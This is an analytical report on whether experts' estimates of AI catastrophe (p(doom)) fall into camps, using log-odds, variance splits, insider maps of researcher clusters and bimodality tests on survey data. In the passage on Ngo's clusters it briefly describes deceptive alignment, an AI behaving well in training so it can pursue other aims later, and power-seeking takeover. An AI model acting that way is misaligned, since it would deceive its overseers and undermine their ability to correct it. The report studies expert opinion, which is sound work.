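# Do estimates of AI catastrophe fall into camps, and do people inside a camp converge?

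## What does it mean to say that the estimates form camps?

P(doom) is shorthand for a person's estimate of the probability that artificial intelligence causes a catastrophe for humanity. The term began in online forums and reached the general press in 2023. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) reports expert estimates ranging from 0% for the machine-learning researcher Yann LeCun, through about 50% for the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, to almost 100% for Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

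A common account of this range divides people into three camps. Researchers around MIRI regard catastrophe as nearly certain, safety staff at AI companies give figures in the tens of percent, and optimists stay below a few percent. On this account, people agree within each camp even though the field as a whole disagrees enormously, which raises the suspicion that they simply adopt the estimates of those around them. This pattern is possible if the camps' estimates are far enough apart. Whether the AI field fits it is a question of fact, and a hard one to answer, partly because two people who quote a p(doom) may mean different things by it.

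### One name for several probabilities

People use "doom" to mean different events. The narrowest meaning is extinction, in which every human dies. A wider meaning includes AI takeover, or disempowerment, in which AI systems end up governing the world and humans may well survive. Existential catastrophe is wider still, covering extinction and any other permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Philosophers have not settled on a definition of that term, and Greaves's *Concepts of existential catastrophe* examines four broad approaches, one of which is human extinction. Some surveys avoid the word "doom". In 2021 Rob Bensinger of MIRI sent two questions to about 117 people who worked on long-term AI risk. According to the forum post *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”*, he asked how likely it was that the value of the future would be "drastically less than it could have been", first because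 humanity did too little technical safety research, and then because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them wanted. A respondent could answer 60% to either question and still think extinction unlikely.

One person's estimate can double depending on which event it covers. Christiano has put the probability of AI takeover at 22%, and the probability that humanity irreversibly spoils its future within ten years of building powerful AI at 46%. The confusion can be worse when two people compare figures. A reader of Isaac King's *Stop talking about p(doom)* (2024) imagined Alice announcing a p(doom) of 90%, meaning disempowerment, and Bob replying that his is about 5%, meaning AI killing everyone. Bob considers disempowerment 95% likely and accepts it for the sake of progress, so he and Alice expect much the same future even though their stated figures are 85 points apart.

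Deadlines and conditions matter as much. King lists, among other readings, the probability that AI kills us within five to ten years, the probability that it does so within 80 to 200 years, and the probability that we die shortly after someone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a system that matches people across most intellectual work). Suppose two researchers both put the chance of catastrophe at 40% if someone builds AGI this century, but one thinks there is a 95% chance that someone will and the other a 25% chance. Their unconditional estimates are then 38% and 10%, and the whole gap comes from their disagreement about how fast the technology advances.

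People can also reach the same estimate for very different reasons. Someone who thinks AGI is 90% likely, and catastrophe 10% likely if it arrives, ends up at 9%, as does someone who swaps the two probabilities. Yudkowsky complains in the thread reproduced in *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* that people with the same number may hold wildly different models of what will happen. He also objects that a useful figure would depend on what humanity does about the risk, which p(doom) leaves unspecified. This is a problem for anyone studying agreement inside camps, because a tight cluster of estimates may contain people who would disagree about nearly everything that led to them.

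King notes that some speakers report an inside view and others an ultimate probability. An inside view, or independent impression, is the estimate a person would give without deferring to anyone. An ultimate probability is an all-things-considered belief, which also takes into account that other thoughtful people see things differently. Someone who gives weight to colleagues' opinions will deliberately report an ultimate probability closer to theirs, so a survey that asks for ultimate probabilities will find more agreement among colleagues than one that asks for inside views.

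Some of the disagreement may be about how much forecasters know rather than how probable catastrophe is. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, discusses a study in which a sceptical group put the risk at 0.1% and a concerned group put it at 25%. Lohn splits a judgement into certainty that catastrophe will come, certainty that it will not, and ignorance, which together add up to one. The probability is the certainty for catastrophe divided by the sum of the two certainties. Sceptics with 0.0005 for catastrophe, 0.4995 against and 0.5 ignorance would get 0.1%, while concerned forecasters with 0.0005 for, 0.0015 against and 0.998 ignorance would get 25%. Both groups would then see equally little positive evidence of catastrophe and would differ only over how much they know against it. Lohn offers this as a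 mathematical possibility and concedes that the groups' stated reasons suggest they do disagree about the case for catastrophe. The brief is also inconsistent about the event being forecast, since the introduction attaches the 25% to existential catastrophe and a later page attaches it to extinction by 2100.

### Four claims in one

Once the figures do refer to the same thing, the three-camp account still runs together four claims, each of which could be true or false on its own:

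- Clustering: the estimates bunch together, with thinly populated stretches of the scale between the bunches.
- Matching: each bunch consists mostly of people from one camp.
- Closeness: the estimates inside a camp lie near one another.
- Influence: they lie near one another because members of the camp move towards each other's views.

This report uses "cluster" for a feature of the numbers and "camp" for a set of people who share an employer, a network or an outlook. Writers often use the words interchangeably. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and concluded that they "cluster into two viewpoints", one of AI as a controllable tool and one of AI as an uncontrollable agent. The evidence is that respondents who agreed that future AIs will be tools without goals of their own also tended to agree that people can always turn a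 misbehaving AI off, and that talk of catastrophe overstates the risk. Two clusters would require a gap between the groups, and these correlations can't show one, because a smooth continuum of opinion with most people somewhere in the middle would produce the same correlations.

People in the same group can also hold similar estimates without the field's estimates forming clusters. For example, staff at one institute might give estimates of 10 to 20%, staff at a second 20 to 30%, and so on up to 50 to 60% at a fifth. Colleagues at each institute would roughly agree with each other, but there would be no gap in the estimates across the field.

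The most important inference, and the one people make most quickly, is that people whose estimates are close have influenced one another. Suppose that ten researchers each write down an estimate and seal it in an envelope before they look for work. The estimates are 2, 3, 4, 15, 30, 45, 60, 88, 90 and 92%. An institute that plans for near-certain catastrophe hires the three people above 85%, because nobody else wants the job. A company that builds AI tools hires the three below 5%, and the other four go into other fields. A year later a surveyor asks the six for their p(doom), and each gives the same figure as before. The estimates now cluster by employer, and no two colleagues differ by more than four points. Hiring alone produced these clusters, through a process that social scientists call sorting, and nobody changed anyone else's estimate. A surveyor who never saw the envelopes could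 not distinguish these six from six people who began far apart and persuaded one another to agree.

For the same reason it helps to keep convergence apart from conformity. Convergence is a fall over time in the spread of estimates within a group, whatever brings it about. If six colleagues with figures between 10% and 60% all read the same striking experiment and end up between 25% and 35%, they have converged, and each may have judged the experiment alone. Conformity means moving one's estimate towards the group's because it is the group's. It can also occur where no convergence shows, for instance when a camp pulls its members together as fast as newcomers with scattered opinions arrive. And a person may conform only in what they say, keeping a different figure to themselves. (Social psychologists would add that discussion can push a like-minded group further out in the direction it already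 leaned, an effect they call group polarization.)

Some insiders suspect that social influence affects the estimates. King writes that many people use a high p(doom) to signal belonging, and Yudkowsky compares the number's social role to that of "some sort of weird astrological sign". Both know the community well, but neither counted anything, and King calls his own post complete speculation.

### Measuring distance: log-odds

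Percentage points are a poor measure of how close two estimates are when the estimates are near 0% or 100%. Estimates of 1% and 0.01% differ by less than one point, yet the first is a hundred times the second. Log-odds avoid this problem. The log-odds of a probability p are the natural logarithm of its odds, ln(p/(1 − p)).

| Probability | Odds | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 to 999 | −6.91 |
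| 1% | 1 to 99 | −4.60 |
| 20% | 1 to 4 | −1.39 |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 0 |
| 95% | 19 to 1 | 2.94 |
| 99% | 99 to 1 | 4.60 |

The scale is symmetrical around 50%, and equal steps on it correspond to equal amounts of evidence. Suppose an observation is ten times as likely if catastrophe is coming as if it is not. By Bayes' rule, it multiplies anyone's odds by ten, which adds 2.3 to their log-odds. It would move one person from 0.1% to about 1% and another from 50% to about 91%. One reader of King's post complained that an estimate good only to within a factor of ten might as well range from 0% to 100%. Another replied that the factor should be applied on the geometric scale, where a factor of ten either side of 10% covers roughly 1% to 50%. That range is wide, but it excludes both LeCun's and Yudkowsky's estimates.

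The choice of scale can change which estimates are closest together. In the study that Lohn cites, the sceptics are at 0.1% and the concerned forecasters at 25%. If we add a person at 95%, the concerned forecasters are closer to the sceptics in percentage points (25 points away, against 70), but closer to the person at 95% in log-odds (4.0 away, against 5.8). Percentage points suit a policymaker who wants to know how much expected harm is at stake, while log-odds suit anyone asking how much evidence it would take to bring two people together. Log-odds have no finite value at 0% or 100%, so an analyst must drop those answers or replace them with something like 0.01%, and the choice of replacement can change the result considerably.

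### Measuring agreement: the variance split

The second tool divides the total disagreement in a field into disagreement within groups and disagreement between them. In an invented example with six people, Group A gives estimates of 1, 2 and 3%, with a mean of 2%, and Group B gives 20, 30 and 40%, with a mean of 30%. The overall mean is 16%.

Subtract 16 from each estimate, square the results and add them up: 225 + 196 + 169 + 16 + 196 + 576 = 1,378. This is the total spread. Now measure each person against their own group's mean instead. Group A yields 1 + 0 + 1 = 2 and group B yields 100 + 0 + 100 = 200, so the spread within groups is 202. Each group mean lies 14 points from the overall mean, and counting that distance once for each of the six people gives 6 × 196 = 1,176 between groups. The parts add up exactly, 202 + 1,176 = 1,378. (Dividing everything by six turns these sums into variances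 and leaves the shares as they are.) About 85% of the disagreement therefore lies between the groups. The same sum in log-odds looks rather different:

| Sum of squared distances | Percentage points | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Within group A | 2 | 0.64 |
| Within group B | 200 | 0.48 |
| Between groups | 1,176 | 14.49 |
| Total | 1,378 | 15.61 |
| Share between groups | 85% | 93% |

In percentage points, group A looks a hundred times as united as group B. In log-odds, group A is slightly less united, because going from 1% to 3% triples the estimate, while going from 20% to 40% only doubles it. Optimists who all say "below a few percent" may look like a tight camp only because estimates that low can't differ by many percentage points.

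A high share of variation between groups also does not show that members of each group agree closely. Members of group B differ by a factor of two, and the 85% comes largely from the distance between groups A and B. Readers therefore need to know the spread inside each group as well as the share. Lohn calls the variation "jarring" even within groups such as AI experts.

### Why the estimates cannot define the camps

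This arithmetic can't show that camps exist if the camps are defined by the estimates themselves. Suppose six people give estimates of 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60%, which are evenly spaced and form no clusters. If the lower three are labelled "optimists" and the upper three "pessimists", 77% of the total spread falls between the groups. If the same six are split into low, middle and high pairs, the share rises to 91%. Both shares are high because the people were grouped by how similar their estimates were. If the six are instead grouped by employer, with those at 10, 30 and 50% at one institute and those at 20, 40 and 60% at another, the share between the groups is under 9%. This result is informative because the grouping didn't depend on the estimates, so the share could have been high or low.

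Several writers sort people into camps without asking for a p(doom). Justen, in *A guide to the AI tribes*, describes AI safety groups by their networks and institutions, such as the LessWrong forum and the funder Open Philanthropy. Max Tegmark (2025), in *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?*, separates people who want to race to superintelligence safely from people who do not want to race at all. Field grouped respondents by profession and found little consensus, within or between groups, on when humanity should build AGI.

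Some of these divisions depend more than others on the estimates themselves. Tegmark's camps are divided by their stance on racing, which presumably depends in part on how dangerous people think the race is. One of the items behind Field's two viewpoints is agreement with the statement that people overstate catastrophic risk, which is close to a p(doom) in words. Employer and profession are more independent of the estimates because an outsider can record them before anyone gives a number, though employers also choose people, as with the sealed envelopes.

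## Who is in which camp, and what numbers do they give?

The table groups people by employer where possible. It covers the camps in the common account, adds people who have left the AI companies, and gives each person's most recent public figure. Optimists share no employer and are grouped only by their outlook, so their low figures are unsurprising. "None" in the event column means that people quote the figure without naming an event, though the speaker may have explained it in the original conversation.

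| Group | Person | Estimate | Event and deadline | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder | 99.5% | AI kills the journalist he was talking to; no deadline | By September 2025 |
| MIRI | Nate Soares, president | No percentage | Everyone dies if anyone builds superintelligent AI | 2025 |
| AI company | Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | Over 10% | AI kills all humans within ten years | September 2026 |
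| AI company | Jason Wolfe, OpenAI | Says he does not know | Literal extinction | September 2026 |
| AI company | Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI | Above 0% | None | October 2025 |
| AI company | Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic | 25% | Things go "really, really badly"; no deadline | September 2025 |
| AI company | Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind | Above 0% | None | February 2024 (history) |
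| AI company | Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, now at Anthropic | 10–90% | None | July 2023 (history) |
| Formerly at a company | Geoffrey Irving, OpenAI and Google DeepMind | 50% | Applies only if someone builds superintelligence | October 2026 |
| Formerly at a company | David Duvenaud, Anthropic | 85% | None | April 2025 |
| Formerly at a company | Daniel Kokotajlo, OpenAI | 70–80% | None | April 2025 |
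| Optimist | "15", a pseudonymous software engineer | Under 1% | Extinction by 2100 | September 2026 |
| Optimist | Marc Andreessen, investor | 0% | None | June 2024 (history) |
| Optimist | Yann LeCun, then at Meta | Under 0.01% | AI takes over or destroys humanity; no deadline | April 2024 (history) |

### What the figures cover

*A.I.'s Prophet of Doom Wants to Shut It All Down* (2025), a New York Times profile, opens with Yudkowsky's estimate of 99.5%, which he gave the writer when they first met. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, lists him at over 95%. In odds, 95% is 19 to 1 and 99.5% is 199 to 1. Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky, argues that the current path leads to extinction and that people still have time to leave it. Someone could accept that argument and still put the overall risk at 40% because they expect governments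 to step in before anyone builds a system that dangerous. Agreement between two co-authors would also be weak evidence that MIRI's staff agree.

Hubinger leads alignment science at Anthropic, researching how to get AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend. On 8 September 2026 his colleague Jacob Coxon resigned and accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Hubinger publicly backed him, writing of the chance that AI kills all humans, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade" (CBS News, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*). In a follow-up, he called the risk from current models low and said he was worried about superintelligence arising once AI systems improve themselves (Hindustan Times, *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?*).

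Hubinger's 2026 statement of "over 10%" doesn't establish that he belongs with the people in the tens of percent, because it gives only a lower bound and would be true whether he believed 12% or 80%. An older forum comment puts him at 80%, without naming an event. He may have changed his mind since then, or the commenter may have had a different question in mind.

Other senior people at Anthropic have given quite different figures. Benjamin Mann, one of its founders, said 0–10% in July 2025, two months before Amodei said 25%. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) reports that after the resignation Amodei said he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him", but that remark can't be converted into a percentage.

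Company staff may not form a single camp. Coxon, who worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, says that many people at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while people at Anthropic understand them well. He also says that executives and senior researchers tone down their language for the press and express fear in private. If so, their published figures understate what they believe. Both claims rest on his account, and he trained models rather than working on their safety. Anna Wang, who moved from Google DeepMind to Anthropic, gives some support to the second claim. In a post that Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces, she called Coxon's view a common sentiment among her peers.

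The chief executives' figures are almost uninformative. Altman calls his probability "big enough to take seriously" and Hassabis calls the risk "worth researching really carefully". An estimate of "above 0%" is compatible with every other estimate in the table except Andreessen's.

Among the optimists, LeCun's figure depends on who reports it. Growiec and Prettner put it at 0%, while TechRadar's *Top AI researcher says AI will end humanity* puts it below 0.01%, which he compared to the chance of an asteroid wiping us out. The difference wouldn't matter to anyone making a decision, but an analyst working in log-odds can use only the second figure. Other optimists give more than one number. One reviewer of Yudkowsky and Soares's book gives 2.6% for misaligned AI killing or disempowering everyone, and perhaps 8% for AI bringing about extinction or permanent disempowerment in some other way.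 The first figure alone would make him an optimist, but the two together come to about 10%, which is Hubinger's lower bound.

### Three maps drawn by insiders

Several insiders have sorted the field into camps. The most detailed grouping is *Five clusters of alignment researchers* by Richard Ngo, a researcher who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI. He names central members of each cluster, most of whom have publicly estimated the chance of catastrophe at some point.

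| Ngo's cluster | Approach or main concern | Central members with a public figure |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI | A misaligned AI that seeks power and hides its aims | Yudkowsky 99.5% (2025) |
| Structural risk | Competition and selection among many AI systems | Andrew Critch 85% (2024), Dan Hendrycks over 80% (2023), David Krueger 75% (undated) |
| Constellation, named after a shared office | Power-seeking AI, studied more speculatively than in mainstream machine learning | Paul Christiano 46% (2023), Holden Karnofsky 10–90% (2022) |
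| Prosaic | Experiments on current kinds of system, with little patience for purely conceptual arguments | Amodei 25% (2025), Leike 10–90% (2023) |
| Mainstream | Robustly useful research, with more concern about misuse than about misalignment | Scott Aaronson 5–50% (2026) |

The first two clusters both consider doom more likely than not, so a survey that recorded only p(doom) might well merge them, but their reasons differ. The MIRI cluster relies on instrumental convergence, meaning that power is useful for almost any goal an AI might have, and on deceptive alignment, in which an AI behaves well during training so that it can pursue other aims later. The structural-risk cluster worries about how many AI systems will interact and about the selective pressures that act on them outside training. If someone found a way to guarantee that any single AI system is honest and does what its owner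 wants, Yudkowsky would lose a large part of his case, but Critch would lose much less of his, because obedient systems working for rival owners could still displace humanity.

The two clusters are also further apart than their percentages suggest. Yudkowsky's odds of 199 to 1 are about 35 times Critch's, which are a little under 6 to 1. Krueger's odds, at 3 to 1, are only about three and a half times Christiano's. If these figures measured the same event, it would take far less evidence to carry someone from the structural-risk cluster to the Constellation cluster than to carry them to MIRI's position. (They don't quite, since Christiano's 46% is his broader figure and covers more than AI takeover.)

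Further down the table, the figures overlap too much to recover Ngo's clusters from them. The order at the top results partly from Ngo describing his first three clusters by how likely their members think doom is. He warns that any such division loses a lot of information.

Aryeh Englander's *Three camps in AI x-risk discussions* divides experts in the wider debate into doomers, worriers and dismissers. Doomers often put the chance of catastrophe above 95% or even 99%. Englander attributes this mostly to the belief that intelligence has a "secret sauce", which an AI either has or lacks. On this view, an AI that acquires it will surpass human ability almost at once, and alignment methods tested on AIs without it will fail. His examples of doomers are Yudkowsky and Connor Leahy. A commenter objected that Leahy is alarmed because he thinks there is no secret sauce left to find and more data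 and computing power will be enough. Englander conceded that some people are probably doomers because they believe AGI is very close. People in the doomer camp, the smallest and most certain of the three, therefore disagree about what intelligence is.

Englander's worriers give estimates from under 0.1% to over 90%, and he guesses that most people in AI safety and policy are worriers. In log-odds that range runs from below −6.9 to above 2.2, so most of the disagreement in the field lies inside a single camp. Dismissers need not have low estimates. Some think that AGI is far off or that alignment will be easy, and Englander puts LeCun in the second group. But he also counts people who accept that the problem may be serious but dislike every proposed remedy, and people who would not much mind if AI replaced humanity, who could put AI takeover at 90% and still be dismissers.

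Max Tegmark divides people by whether they favour racing to superintelligence. This splits Englander's middle camp, where some worriers favour pushing ahead and others call that reckless. Tegmark notes that people on both sides, including Amodei, Hassabis and Altman, signed a 2023 warning about extinction, but that they split over a 2025 statement against racing to superintelligence. He offered the statement to heads of leading American AI companies, and none signed. He cautions that a person's employer doesn't settle which side they are on, because someone at one of the top companies told him he would sign if he weren't afraid for his career.

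Even well-known people fall into different camps depending on the map. Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, gives an estimate of over 80% and belongs to Ngo's structural-risk cluster, which is next to MIRI. Englander recommends his writing as an introduction to the worriers. Amodei is a central member of one of Ngo's less pessimistic clusters and, as head of a company building frontier AI, an obvious candidate for Tegmark's racing side. Yet his estimate of 25% would make him a worrier under Englander's division, alongside people who want his company to stop. LeCun doesn't fit on Ngo's map because he doesn't do alignment research.

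### People between the camps

Duvenaud and Kokotajlo worked at AI companies but give figures that, on the common account, would come from people close to MIRI. Both had left before stating the figures in the table. People with high estimates may be more likely to leave, or people may speak more freely once they have left, and a list of names isn't enough to tell which. Not everyone who stays is more relaxed. Drake Thomas of Anthropic wrote, in a post that Zeteo reproduces, that he would give up all his equity for a 1% higher chance of getting through the situation alive, though he gave no probability of doom.

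Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in 2023, could be placed with company safety staff or with people who think doom more likely than not, depending on which of his numbers one uses. In June 2024 he gave 10–20% as his all-things-considered belief and more than 50% as his independent impression. Growiec and Prettner quote about 50%, while The Conversation's *Does AI pose an existential risk?* quotes 10–20% and applies it to extinction within three decades. Harford's *The problem with P(doom)* (2026) reports that Hinton told the BBC in September 2026 that 10% was "not unreasonable" and that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate".

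Outside the companies and institutes, people who share arguments give quite different estimates. Liron Shapira, who hosts the interview programme *Doom Debates*, defends much of Yudkowsky's case but puts his own p(doom) at 50%. In *Justin Helps (@Primer on YouTube) is Worried about AI Takeover*, one of Shapira's guests, the science educator Justin Helps, gives 70% by 2100 but only 5% by 2040, because he doubts that AGI will exist by then. He puts the chance that an AI capable of killing everyone would do so at about 95%. He could fall into any of the three camps, depending on which question he is asked.

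The economist Noah Smith raised his estimate after deciding that he had neglected the more realistic catastrophes. He told Shapira that he had concentrated on the scenarios Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom had told him to think about, such as an AI that turns everything into paperclips. Smith became more worried by moving away from MIRI's picture of the danger, so it is hard to say that he moved towards any camp.

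Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, signed the 2023 statement on extinction, but in Shapira's *AI Will Take Our Jobs But SPARE Our Lives* he calls it "very unlikely" that humans would let technology run amok until it decided to get rid of them. His main concern is that AI will take people's work and leave them without a purpose, and he has warned about AI and jobs for more than ten years. He therefore doesn't fit well among either the worriers, where his signature would put him, or the optimists, despite his low estimate.

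### People who won't give a number

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two academics who write about the limits of AI, reject attempts to estimate the probability of AI catastrophe. They argue, in a passage quoted by Shendruk, that forecasters have no special knowledge, evidence or models that would make "their hunches more credible than yours or ours or anyone else's". Shendruk contrasts these forecasts with estimates of the chance of rain, which are based on physics and long records, and of the chance of dying in a plane crash, which are based on a century of safety data. Extinction by AI has no comparable record. On this view, averaging many guesses doesn't help, because it adds no evidence.

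In *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, Gold (2026) objects that when Anthropic's head of alignment science says 10%, journalists and other non-specialists take it for an expert measurement, although no field has a track record of predicting such events. Harford objects that it is hard to hold forecasters accountable for these estimates. The psychologist Philip Tetlock made forecasting testable by having forecasters define the event, set a deadline and wait to see whether it happened, but this is of little use when the event would leave nobody to check the answer.

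The Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project that Harford describes and in which Tetlock is involved, offers a partial reply. It uses AI programs as forecasters and asks them about disasters of different sizes, from the loss of a thousand lives or a billion pounds up to the death of a tenth of the world's population. The smaller disasters are observable, so forecasters can build a record on them before anyone relies on their view of the larger ones. For the largest, the programs give a probability of less than 0.5% by 2030 and less than 5% by 2050. I would put limited weight on this approach here, because skill at predicting accidents may not carry over to a catastrophe that happens by a different mechanism.

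Some people who decline to give a number still think the risk is serious. Wolfe says he doesn't know his probability of literal extinction, but in the same post he calls the pace of AI "frankly terrifying" and says humanity will be lucky to find a safe path. Yudkowsky dislikes p(doom), and in *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he and Soares criticise "ghoulishly trading p(doom) numbers at parties". They argue that even 5% would justify shutting the field down, so the exact figure hardly matters to them. People on every side of the debate therefore decline to give numbers, and any study of the numbers leaves them out. If sceptics decline more often than worried people, the average of the remaining estimates will be too high.

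### Why a list of famous names can't show clusters

Whether estimates appear to fall into camps can depend on who is listed. Shendruk's article includes a typical list of five people: Altman above 0%, Amodei at 10–25%, Elon Musk at 10–30%, Hendrycks above 80% and Yudkowsky above 95%. These estimates appear to form two clusters, with nothing between 30% and 80%. Adding Christiano at 46%, Irving and Shapira at 50%, Krueger at 75% and Kokotajlo at 70–80% fills the gap.

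People who choose whom to feature tend to favour those with striking views. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), Coxon's resignation post drew more than 110 million views. Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, observes that some of the most extreme views of the risk were the ones that reached the public. When Zeteo copied the posts it collected, Hubinger's ">10%" had 40.2 million views and Wolfe's admission that he didn't know had 506,000, about an eightieth as many. Hubinger is more senior and posted first, so the estimate alone doesn't explain the gap. Still, a reader who relied on the most-viewed posts would have seen Hubinger's figure and missed Wolfe's uncertainty. Less famous people seem to see less risk. Three of the five experts whom The Conversation asked said that AI poses no existential risk, and in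 a 2022 forecasting tournament with 169 participants, Shendruk reports, no group's median for extinction by 2100 exceeded 4.75%.

Figures also change as people repeat them. Hubinger wrote "over 10%" and "within the next decade", but CNN's *‘Gambling with our lives’* reported under 10%, and Shendruk gave an earlier deadline, 2030. One online list puts Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, at about 5–50% with a date of 2025, but the figure comes from a 2011 interview. The 10–90% attributed to Karnofsky comes from 2022, when he wrote that he had little sympathy for anyone whose probability of AI takeover, if powerful AI arrived soon, lay outside that range. It was not his own estimate. Christiano is often listed at 50%, but *OpenAI’s former top safety researcher says there’s a ‘10 to 20% chance’* (Bove, 2023) gives his estimate as 10–20% for an AI takeover in which many or most humans die.

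These differences matter for clustering because they are as large as the gaps between the supposed camps. Hubinger's figure is for extinction in the next ten years, and Amodei's is for things going very badly at any time. If both were asked about extinction by 2100, Hubinger's figure would stay the same or rise, while Amodei's might well fall.

The last difficulty is that people's estimates often determine which camp they are put in. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* pokes fun at AI researchers who introduce themselves as "an under 10% guy" or "a 50+ guy". Journalists and podcast hosts often sort their guests this way too, and Englander put Leahy beside Yudkowsky largely because both were nearly certain of catastrophe. People in a camp formed this way are guaranteed to give similar estimates. If Hubinger announced an estimate of 80%, many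 readers would move him to the doomers, though his employer, colleagues and research would be the same.

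## Do the numbers themselves show separate clusters?

We can check for clusters by sorting the estimates from lowest to highest, without names or employers, and looking for a gap. Statisticians have two standard ways of doing this, but both have problems when applied to p(doom) data.

### Counting peaks

Hartigan's dip test uses the cumulative curve, which gives the share of people at or below each number. If the estimates have one peak, the curve gets steeper up to the peak and flatter after it, and if they have a second peak, the curve then steepens again. The dip is the largest distance between the actual curve and the closest one-peaked curve. It is near zero when a large sample has one peak, and it reaches its maximum of 0.25 when half the people give one number and half give another. To see whether chance could explain a dip, the analyst draws thousands of samples of the same size from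 a flat distribution and counts how many have a dip at least as large.

The other method is to compare mixture models. A one-component model describes the estimates with a single bell curve, which takes two numbers, a mean and a standard deviation. A two-component model blends two bell curves and takes five: two means, two standard deviations and the share of people in the first group. The bigger model always fits at least as well, so analysts penalize it for its three extra numbers. Under one common rule, the Bayesian information criterion, the two-component model must improve the log-likelihood (a measure of fit) by at least 5.5 in a sample of 40, and by 10.8 in a sample of 1,321. That is 0.14 per person in the small sample and 0.008 in the large one, so analysts can establish two groups from a small survey only if the groups are very distinct.

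A distribution with two components can still have only one peak. Two equally large bell curves of the same width merge into a single peak unless their centres are more than two standard deviations apart. It also often takes two bell curves to describe a lopsided distribution with a single peak.

Samples of about 40 are common in this field. Bensinger's 2021 survey, for example, drew 44 replies, according to *“Existential risk from AI” survey results*. If an analyst sorts 40 estimates from a flat distribution into ten equal bins, each bin will hold four estimates on average. But there is about a 52% chance that at least one of the eight inner bins will hold one estimate or none. About half of such surveys would therefore show a gap that looks convincing on a chart, even if the field had no clusters.

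### The poll that looked two-peaked

A post on the LessWrong forum discussed a poll about AI extinction in which the lowest and highest of four options were the most popular. The poster reasoned that if respondents disagreed only about many small probabilities, their answers would form a bell curve, so the two peaks meant that respondents were using fundamentally different methods. A commenter replied that the choice of options could have produced the peaks. On a log-odds scale, the two middle options each cover a limited range, while the lowest and highest extend to minus and plus infinity. If opinions are spread widely enough, most people will choose one of the end options even if opinion varies smoothly. The commenter found the votes consistent with a single bell curve centred on log-odds of −2.5, or about 8%, with a standard deviation of 5.

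Suppose the options were under 1%, 1–10%, 10–50% and over 50%, which puts the boundaries at log-odds of −4.60, −2.20 and 0. The first boundary is 0.42 standard deviations below the centre of the commenter's curve, since (−4.60 + 2.5)/5 = −0.42, and 34% of a bell curve lies below that point. The other two boundaries are 0.06 and 0.5 standard deviations above the centre. The third column of the table shows the resulting shares, which form two piles with a dip between them even though the curve has a single smooth hump.

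| Option | Width in log-odds | One broad bell curve | Two separate camps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1% | Unlimited | 34% | 33% |
| 1–10% | 2.4 | 19% | 19% |
| 10–50% | 2.2 | 17% | 17% |
| Over 50% | Unlimited | 31% | 31% |

The last column comes from a very different population, in which 52% of people belong to a camp centred on 0.7% and 48% to a camp centred on 59%, each with a standard deviation of 1 in log-odds. The odds at the two centres differ by a factor of about 200, yet the four shares are almost the same as before. Such a poll therefore cannot distinguish one peak from two, so the commenter was right that it is no evidence for two.

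The commenter's curve is also very broad, with one voter in six above 92% and one in six below 0.06%. Its spread of five units of log-odds is about seven bits of evidence, or a factor of roughly 150 in the odds. The commenter described it as only a few bits.

The poster and the commenter could both be right about the number of peaks, because it depends on the scale. Near 0% and 100%, estimates that are far apart in log-odds are close together in percentages. (To convert the height of the curve from log-odds to probabilities, divide it by p(1 − p), which is tiny near 0% and 100%.) The commenter's curve has one peak in log-odds. In percentages, the same curve has about 7% of people per percentage point around 1%, 0.3% per point around 50% and 3% per point around 99%, so it has two peaks. The poster's inference still fails, because many small disagreements that add up in log-odds would produce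 such a curve even if people didn't use different methods. A gap is more reliable evidence of clusters than a peak, because a range of estimates that nobody holds is empty on every scale.

### Round numbers among machine-learning authors

The largest samples come from AI Impacts, a research group that surveys people who publish at leading machine-learning venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the group's 2023 survey. Each respondent got one of three questions about AI causing human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The general version drew 1,321 answers, with a median of 5%. Kauk (*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, 2026) calculates a mean of 16.2% and a standard deviation of 23 percentage points from the same answers. The middle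 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%.

Most answers are therefore low, with a long tail of higher ones. At most about one respondent in twenty answered above 70%, so people who share Yudkowsky's near certainty are rare among machine-learning authors. They could still form a small second peak, which these summary figures wouldn't show.

A test for peaks would run into another problem first. People who state probabilities prefer round numbers such as 1, 5, 10 and 50%, and statisticians call the resulting pile-ups heaping. It shows even in the published summaries. At least half of the 1,321 answered 5% or less, because that is the median, and 47% answered 10% or more. No more than about 3% can have answered anything in between, such as 6, 7 or 8%. Read literally, this is a sparse region with a crowd on either side, yet nobody would call people who say 5% and people who say 10% rival camps. A dip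 test on so many answers would almost certainly reject a single peak because of heaps like these. A large sample gets rid of chance gaps, but it also makes rounding look like disagreement. (People may choose 50% for a different reason, to say that they have no idea.)

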